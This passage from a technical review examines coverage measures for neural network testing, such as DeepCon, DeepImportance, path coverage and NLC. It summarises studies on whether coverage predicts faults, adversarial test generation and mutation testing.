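Relevance propagation takes one forward and one backward pass, which is similar to DeepCon's trace. Comparing the result with the training data takes longer. Xie and colleagues timed the measures on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with VGG-16, and found that neuron coverage took about 2 seconds, DeepImportance 3, structural path coverage 91 and its activation-based version 136. For each of the two path measures, 35 seconds of that time went to extracting the paths.

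These times don't include the preparation, which is extracting paths for the training images. At the same rate, this would take about half an hour for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs, the rate was about 60 seconds per 1,000 images, so a million training images would take almost 17 hours. A tester does this once for each network and repeats it after every retraining.

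However, path coverage has far fewer units to record. A network with ten classes, seven clusters per class and 15 layers would have 210,000 buckets, compared with DeepCon's 126 million contributions in VGG-19.

#### Dependence on training data

DeepCon needs only the trained network and the test inputs, so an outside tester can use it without access to the training data. All the other measures in the table need training data to choose neurons or features, or to define normal behaviour. But they can show that an input is unusual for the class the network predicts, or for the training data as a whole, even if every connection it uses is already covered.

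The training data also limit what these measures can detect. DeepImportance assigns a new kind of input to an existing combination, so the input may not raise coverage. It is more likely to raise path coverage, which has separate buckets for low similarity. But a meaningless pattern of pixels would also raise path coverage if it produced an unusual path.

#### Gradient targets

DeepImportance would be the easiest of these measures to combine with gradient ascent. A generator could choose an uncovered combination and reduce the squared distance between the selected neurons' outputs and the cluster centres:

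$$obj(x) = -\sum_n \big(o_n(x) - v_n\big)^2$$

Here $v_n$ is the target centre for neuron $n$. Once the distance is small enough, the input must belong to that combination, so the objective matches the coverage rule more closely than DeepCon-Gen's. The search can still fail if the combination is impossible or the neurons are inactive on the seed.

A tester might also replace the contribution in DeepCon-Gen's objective with its relevance. In a ReLU network without biases, relevance is the contribution times the gradient of the class score with respect to the receiving neuron's sum, and that gradient stays constant as long as the same neurons remain active. When this gradient is positive, the contribution and its relevance therefore rise fastest in the same direction, and a method that uses only the signs of the objective's gradient takes the same step for both.

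Relevance would be more useful for deciding which contributions to target. DeepCon-Gen picks uncovered contributions at random, including those into neurons that barely affect the score. A tester could compare two groups of uncovered contributions from the same layer, one with high relevance on the seeds and one with low. If targeting the first group led to more errors with the same number and size of steps, that would be direct evidence for weighting contributions by their effect on the decision.

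## Studies of whether coverage predicts faults

A coverage measure helps to find errors only if test sets with higher coverage tend to reveal more of them. Several groups tested this assumption between 2020 and 2022. None of their experiments included DeepCon, DeepImportance or path coverage, and the measures they compared all use neuron outputs without connection weights or relevance. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about contribution coverage, but they show which other explanations a direct test would have to rule out.

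### Test sets of equal size

A larger test set usually has higher coverage and also contains more errors, so the two can rise together even if coverage does not predict errors. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, give an example with ResNet-20 and $k$-multisection coverage. A set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images had 58.53% coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised this to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%, so the increase with adversarial examples is not evidence that the measure responds to errors.

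Their main experiment therefore kept the size of the test sets fixed. For nine networks, including two that steer cars and one that recognizes speech, they built sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs. Each set mixed ordinary inputs with a random share of adversarial ones. They built 500 sets for each combination of network, size and attack.

Chen and colleagues then computed the Spearman correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs. This correlation compares two rankings of the same $n$ test sets. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of set $i$, and no sets tie, it is

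$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. If four test sets rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 by coverage but 2, 1, 4 and 3 by share of adversarial inputs, each set's two ranks differ by 1, so the correlation is 0.6.

The results for the six image classifiers, with 1,000 images per set and Carlini and Wagner's attack, were as follows:

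| Network | Images | Neuron coverage | $k$-multisection | Strong neuron activation | Likelihood-based surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | −0.18 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | −0.26 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-100 | 0.06 | −0.24 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| VGG-19 | ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
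| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −0.26 | 0.24 | 0.12 | −0.01 |

Across the 29 combinations of network and attack, neuron coverage never had a correlation above 0.34. The $k$-multisection measure reached 0.4, the study's threshold for a moderate correlation, only once, and its correlation was significantly negative in 13 cases. Strong neuron activation coverage did best among the measures that count parts of the network, but it reached 0.4 in only five cases.

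#### Adversarial examples as a substitute for errors

The correlation between a coverage measure and the share of adversarial images can depend on the attack used to generate them. On ResNet-20, the correlation for strong neuron activation coverage was 0.72 with the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, but only 0.14 with Carlini and Wagner's attack. Chen and colleagues explain that the single-step method does not minimize the size of its changes. Its images can lie far from ordinary ones and push neurons beyond the range seen in training, which is what this measure counts.

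Coverage predicted faults even less well on ordinary images alone. Chen and colleagues compared coverage with the share of inputs that the network got wrong, and no correlation exceeded 0.20 for any of the seven measures. They attribute this to the small number of errors. That explanation is plausible for LeNet-5, which makes about 13 errors per 1,000 MNIST images, but less so for the two ImageNet networks, which misclassify about a third of their test images.

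Experiments on contribution coverage should include ordinary errors as well as adversarial ones, because a measure might respond to distorted pixels but not to an ordinary photograph that the network misclassifies.

#### The case for surprise coverage

Likelihood-based surprise coverage did best in the study, with a moderate or stronger correlation for five of the nine networks. It uses the training data to estimate how likely a layer's outputs are for the predicted class, and gives unlikely outputs a high surprise score. It then divides the range of scores into 1,000 sections and measures the share of them that a test set hits. Chen and colleagues conclude that comparing a network's behaviour with its training data is more promising than counting which parts of the network a test reaches.

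However, the measure depends heavily on the top of the range. Chen and colleagues set it to the highest score among the available test inputs, including adversarial ones. When they lowered it to exclude the top 10% of scores, the correlation under the single-step attack fell from 0.91 to 0.08 on LeNet-5 and from 0.71 to −0.86 on ResNet-20. Many of the excluded scores probably came from adversarial images, so test sets with more of these images had fewer images that could raise coverage. Testers have no established rule for choosing this limit.

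This result is more encouraging for path coverage than for DeepCon, because path coverage also compares inputs with training data. The study supports such comparisons in general, but not the use of relevance to choose neurons.

### Coverage as an added goal of an attack

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when a generator tries to raise coverage, which a correlation over existing images does not show. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, they added a coverage goal to two standard attacks, Carlini and Wagner's and projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeats the single-step method while keeping the total change within a fixed limit.

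The Carlini and Wagner version looks for a change $\delta$ to the input $x$ that minimises

$$a\,L\big(h(x + \delta),\, y\big) + \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty + \lambda \sum_l D\big(out_l(x + \delta),\, U\big)$$

The first term, scaled by the constant $a$, falls as the output of the network $h$ moves away from the correct label $y$. The second term is the largest change to any pixel. In the third, $out_l$ is the set of neuron outputs in layer $l$, and $D$ measures how far their distribution is from the uniform distribution $U$, in which all neurons are equally active. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly the attack favors spreading activity over more neurons.

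If two neurons supply 90% and 10% of a layer's output, $D$ is about 0.37. It falls to 0 when each supplies half. Spreading activity more evenly can activate inactive neurons, but it can also reduce strong activations below a high threshold. For one steering network, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 fell by an average of 16% relative to the original images.

Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, using six classifiers and two steering networks. They compared neuron coverage at four thresholds with three properties of the test sets:

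| Property | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of successful attacks | 2 | 33 | 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 | 44 | 64 |
| Even spread of predictions over the classes | 3 | 21 | 64 |

They conclude that higher coverage leads to fewer defects, less natural images and more biased predictions. The correlations support a weaker conclusion about defects. The count of 33 includes very small values, such as −0.04, and the total of 64 includes eight combinations for which the paper gives no correlation. The average correlation across the networks was between −0.08 and 0.10 for seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold. The eighth was −0.38, for Carlini and Wagner's attack at a threshold of 0, where most neurons were already active on the original images.

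The correlations also varied widely between networks. The two strong positive correlations, 0.76 and 0.75, both came from one fully connected network with ten hidden layers. A similar network with five hidden layers had correlations of −0.23 and −0.18 in the same two conditions. A tester therefore could not know in advance whether raising neuron coverage would help or hurt on a new network.

#### What the added goal costs

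More directly, the average success rate fell as the weight $\lambda$ on the coverage goal increased, from 65% at 0 to 53% at 1 and 35% at 100,000. This is good evidence that the goal interferes with the attack, but an unrelated goal might do the same. For example, having to keep an image's average brightness constant would also leave an attack fewer ways to change the prediction. Repeating the experiment with such a goal would show how much of the drop is due to coverage.

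Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their finding as a lack of correlation. They do not call neuron coverage useless, but they warn against making it the objective of test generation. That warning is relevant to DeepCon-Gen, whose objective does not reward errors or natural images.

Contribution coverage might affect the spread of predictions differently from neuron coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues explain the bias by noting that some classes activate more neurons than others, so raising neuron coverage pushes images towards those classes. Under DeepCon's output-class rule, a generator that targets uncovered contributions in the output layer would instead tend to produce images that the network assigns to classes the test set had seldom reached. This would make the predictions more varied, but would not necessarily help find faults.

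Replacing the third term with the value of an uncovered contribution could adapt the experiment to contributions. If errors became more frequent or more varied as $\lambda$ grew, the contribution goal would be improving the attack.

### Coverage-guided search compared with direct attacks

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between deep neural network model coverage criteria and model quality*, found that PGD uncovered more defects than DeepHunter, a generator that alters images at random and uses coverage to decide which results to keep. The 2022 replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison on 13 trained networks and added a set of satellite images and the single-step attack. It measured coverage using neuron coverage and five finer measures of neuron outputs.

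The replication confirmed that the gradient attacks caused mispredictions significantly more often, with a $p$-value below 0.001. If the two kinds of method were equally effective, a difference this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. Unlike the gradient attacks, DeepHunter can rotate and blur images. To check whether these changes made it less effective, the researchers tested one version with only rotations and similar changes, and another with only changes to brightness, contrast, noise and individual pixels. They found no significant difference between the two versions.

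The comparison does not isolate the effect of coverage, because the methods also search differently. PGD follows the gradient of the loss at every step, while DeepHunter makes random changes. DeepCon-Gen also follows gradients, so its disadvantage might be smaller than DeepHunter's.

#### Images that raise coverage and images that do not

Another experiment in the replication comes closer to isolating coverage. The researchers retrained each network as follows:

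1. Split the training set into several parts.
2. Apply random changes to the images in one part.
3. Keep the altered images that the current network mislabels and that raise its coverage.
4. Add them to the training set, retrain the network, and continue with the next part.

They then repeated the process, but kept mislabelled images that did not raise coverage. Both groups therefore contained only errors and differed only in their effect on coverage. If errors that raise coverage are especially informative, the first group should have produced better networks.

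The researchers compared the retrained networks on eleven measures of quality, such as the share of adversarial examples that fooled them and their confidence in the wrong answer. None of the differences was statistically significant ($p$-values from 0.079 to 0.487). This is evidence against a large benefit, but it does not rule out a small one, because the paper's table of these tests lists the $p$-values without the sizes of the differences.

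The same design would suit contribution coverage. A tester could generate mispredictions, divide them by whether they activate a new contribution, and retrain on equal numbers from each group. This would also avoid the problem with RNNCon's retraining experiment, where extra training could have caused the gain.

#### Failures that direct attacks leave in place

The replication also contains evidence in favour of coverage-driven generators. Retraining on PGD or single-step examples did not protect networks against DeepHunter's images and, on average, made them less accurate on those images. The same was true when DeepHunter could use only pixel-level changes. The researchers conclude that coverage-driven methods uncover different defects, although fewer of them.

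A developer who used only gradient attacks would therefore miss some failures. But DeepHunter's random changes could have found the additional failures without guidance from coverage, and the replication does not report a version that ignored coverage. A run of DeepCon-Gen on already covered contributions would provide the same kind of control.

In the replication, retraining also significantly lowered accuracy on the original images, whereas Du and colleagues found small gains after retraining on RNNCon's images. The two experiments used different networks and amounts of generated data, so neither result shows how retraining on DeepCon-Gen's images would affect accuracy.

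### Coverage and distinct faults

The studies so far count mispredictions or successful attacks. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* instead compares coverage with the number of distinct faults a test set reveals, using only ordinary images.

To find the faults, the researchers collected every image that a network mispredicted in its training and test data. They used VGG-16 to describe each image by 512 features, and added its correct and predicted labels. They compressed these descriptions and grouped similar ones, counting each group as one fault. The six networks had between 85 and 187 faults each.

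To check the groups, they took the ten largest from each of two CIFAR-10 networks, retrained the network with 85% of one group's images added to the training data, and tested it on the remaining 15%. The original networks had, by definition, misclassified all these images. After retraining, average accuracy on the remaining images was 66.6% for one network and 69.0% for the other, compared with 27.7% and 29.8% on images from other groups. The difference suggests that the errors in a group tend to share a cause, although fixing one fault also repaired some errors in other groups.

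#### Correlations with faults

For each network, the researchers drew 60 random test sets of each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They measured seven kinds of coverage and two kinds of diversity, and correlated each with the number of faults. With six networks and five sizes, each measure had 30 chances to show a significant positive correlation:

| Measure | Significant positive correlations out of 30 |
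|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of image features | 10 |
| $k$-multisection neuron coverage | 5 |
| Top-$k$ neuron coverage | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0 |

Geometric diversity requires no access to the network under test. If $V$ is a matrix with one row of image features for each image in the test set $S$, it is

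$$G(S) = \det(V V^{\top})$$

The diversity of a set of images is the squared volume that their feature vectors span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. If the second image's features are instead (0.9, 0.1), close to those of the first, the diversity is only 0.01.

The table makes the difference between the measures look larger than it is. With 60 test sets, a correlation is significant only above about 0.25. Geometric diversity was usually just above this level, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.39 on the four networks whose figures are fully legible, and coverage was sometimes just below it. On a LeNet-4 network for pictures of clothing, $k$-multisection coverage had an average correlation of 0.25 over the five sizes, close to the 0.29 for geometric diversity, but only two of its results were significant, compared with five for geometric diversity.

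Of the 210 correlations tested between coverage measures and faults, 18 were positive and significant, while chance alone would produce about five. This comparison is rough because all the measures used the same test sets, so the tests were not independent. Coverage may therefore have a weak relationship with faults, but one this weak and irregular would be of little use to a tester.

Geometric diversity may also have had an advantage, because it and the fault groups both use features from VGG-16. A test set with varied features is likely to contain images from more groups. To address this, the researchers grouped all the test images, both correctly and incorrectly classified, and checked whether test sets that covered more of these groups also revealed more faults. They found no significant positive correlation on the two networks they tested. This result reduces the concern but does not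 remove it, since the number of groups is a coarser measure than geometric diversity.

The method could also undervalue measures of a network's internal behaviour, since it may count two similar images as one fault even if they fail because of different connections. A tester could check this for contribution coverage by comparing the activated contributions of images within each group.

#### The measures left out

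The researchers selected four recent measures but could use only two, both based on surprise. DeepImportance produced execution errors on the convolutional and LeNet networks, and the researchers could not resolve these errors even after contacting its developers. Sign-sign coverage gave results on LeNet-1 that differed from the original paper's and failed to run on the other networks.

Sign-sign coverage and DeepImportance were the two candidates closest to contribution coverage, because the first examines connected pairs of neurons and the second uses relevance. Their absence leaves a gap in the evidence but doesn't count against them. DeepCon would share the practical problem that kept them out, because its paper gives no rule for contributions in convolutional layers.

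### Planted faults

In mutation testing, a tester plants a fault and checks which test sets reveal it, instead of grouping mispredictions. For a neural network, the tester might alter some weights or corrupt the training data, then look for inputs on which the altered network behaves differently from the original. Each fault then has a known cause, but the results depend on whether planted faults resemble those that arise in training.

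The problem is especially serious for contribution coverage. Suppose that a tester changes the weight of one connection from $w$ to $w'$. If the sending neuron's output is $o$, the receiving neuron's sum changes by

$$(w' - w)\,o$$

If a neuron outputs 0.4, changing the weight on an outgoing connection from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.16 to the next neuron's sum. A test for which the neuron outputs 0 cannot reveal the change, because the sum stays the same. An activated contribution is never zero, so changing its weight always alters the sum for a test that activated it before the change. The backward trace also tends to select connections that lead to the predicted class, where a change is more likely to matter.

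Contribution coverage would therefore be well suited, almost by definition, to finding single altered weights. That would help detect damaged memory or tampering with a stored network. Success at this would be weak evidence about ordinary faults, because training adjusts all the weights together and may spread a mistaken pattern over thousands of them. Damaging the training data would be a fairer test, since the network would then learn the fault through training.

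### Coverage of a whole layer

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) argue in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* that neuron coverage has had poor results because single neurons are the wrong unit, not because coverage is the wrong approach. Their measure, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), treats a layer as the unit and describes how the outputs of its neurons vary together.

A small example shows what measures of single neurons miss. Suppose that two test sets produce the following outputs from neurons P and Q:

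| Test | First set: P, Q | Second set: P, Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each neuron outputs 0 twice and 1 twice in both sets, so the two sets have the same neuron coverage and the same $k$-multisection coverage. But the neurons always agree in the first set and are unrelated in the second, so their covariance, a measure of how much their outputs rise and fall together, is 0.25 in the first and 0 in the second.

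Yuan and colleagues set out eight requirements for a coverage measure. Four concern the outputs, which the measure should treat as continuous values, accounting for their correlations, distribution and density. The other four are practical. The measure should run as matrix operations, update with little computation for each new input, need few settings, and be able to use training data.

DeepCon meets some of the practical requirements. A tester can compute all the contributions in a fully connected layer as one matrix of products, and the work for a new input does not grow with the number of earlier tests. But it needs a threshold, uses no training data and reduces each contribution to active or inactive. It responds to combinations of outputs because it compares contributions on the same input, but it doesn't record which contributions were active together.

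#### NLC's results and the objections

Yuan and colleagues tested NLC on nine networks, including some that process text and some that generate images. They report a significant correlation between NLC and the diversity of a test suite, and more varied and natural-looking errors when NLC guides the search. If this correlation holds up, NLC differs from earlier measures in this respect. In the fault-grouping study, only 13 of 175 correlations between coverage and geometric diversity were positive and significant.

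Diversity is still an indirect goal. In the fault-grouping study, even the best diversity measure correlated only modestly with faults, so a measure that predicts diversity may predict faults less well. The errors that NLC finds are more direct evidence, but evaluating them requires the same controls as for other generators, including equal numbers of tests and equal changes to the images.

In their January 2026 review, Kim and colleagues object that a measure like NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. Their variance example also shows that the order of the tests can matter. If a generator keeps only inputs that raise the variance, and its candidates produce outputs of 10, −10, 5 and −5 in that order, it keeps the first two and ends with a variance of 100. If 5 and −5 arrive first, it keeps all four and ends with a variance of 62.5.

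Neuron coverage and contribution coverage don't have this problem. The review's objection therefore supports keeping countable units, but it doesn't show that they predict faults.

NLC also leaves out connection weights. Rescaling a ReLU neuron as described earlier would therefore cut the variance of its output by a factor of 10,000 without changing any prediction. Analyzing how contributions vary together would combine the strengths of the two approaches, but storing the covariance of every pair would be impractical, since even LeNet-1, with 5,932 contributions, has about 17.6 million pairs.

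### Evidence from language models

Studies of language models have not yet tested whether contribution coverage predicts faults. MNCOVER measures attention weights but not the signals they scale, and Ren and colleagues tested criteria computed from neuron outputs.

Test-set size is also harder to control in language models. A transformer processes every token, so 100 prompts of 200 tokens give its neurons ten times as many chances to activate as 100 prompts of 20 tokens. Longer prompts may also be harder to answer, so coverage and errors could rise together because of length alone, even if every test set had the same number of prompts. A study of contribution coverage in these models would have to match test sets by token count, and preferably by task difficulty too.
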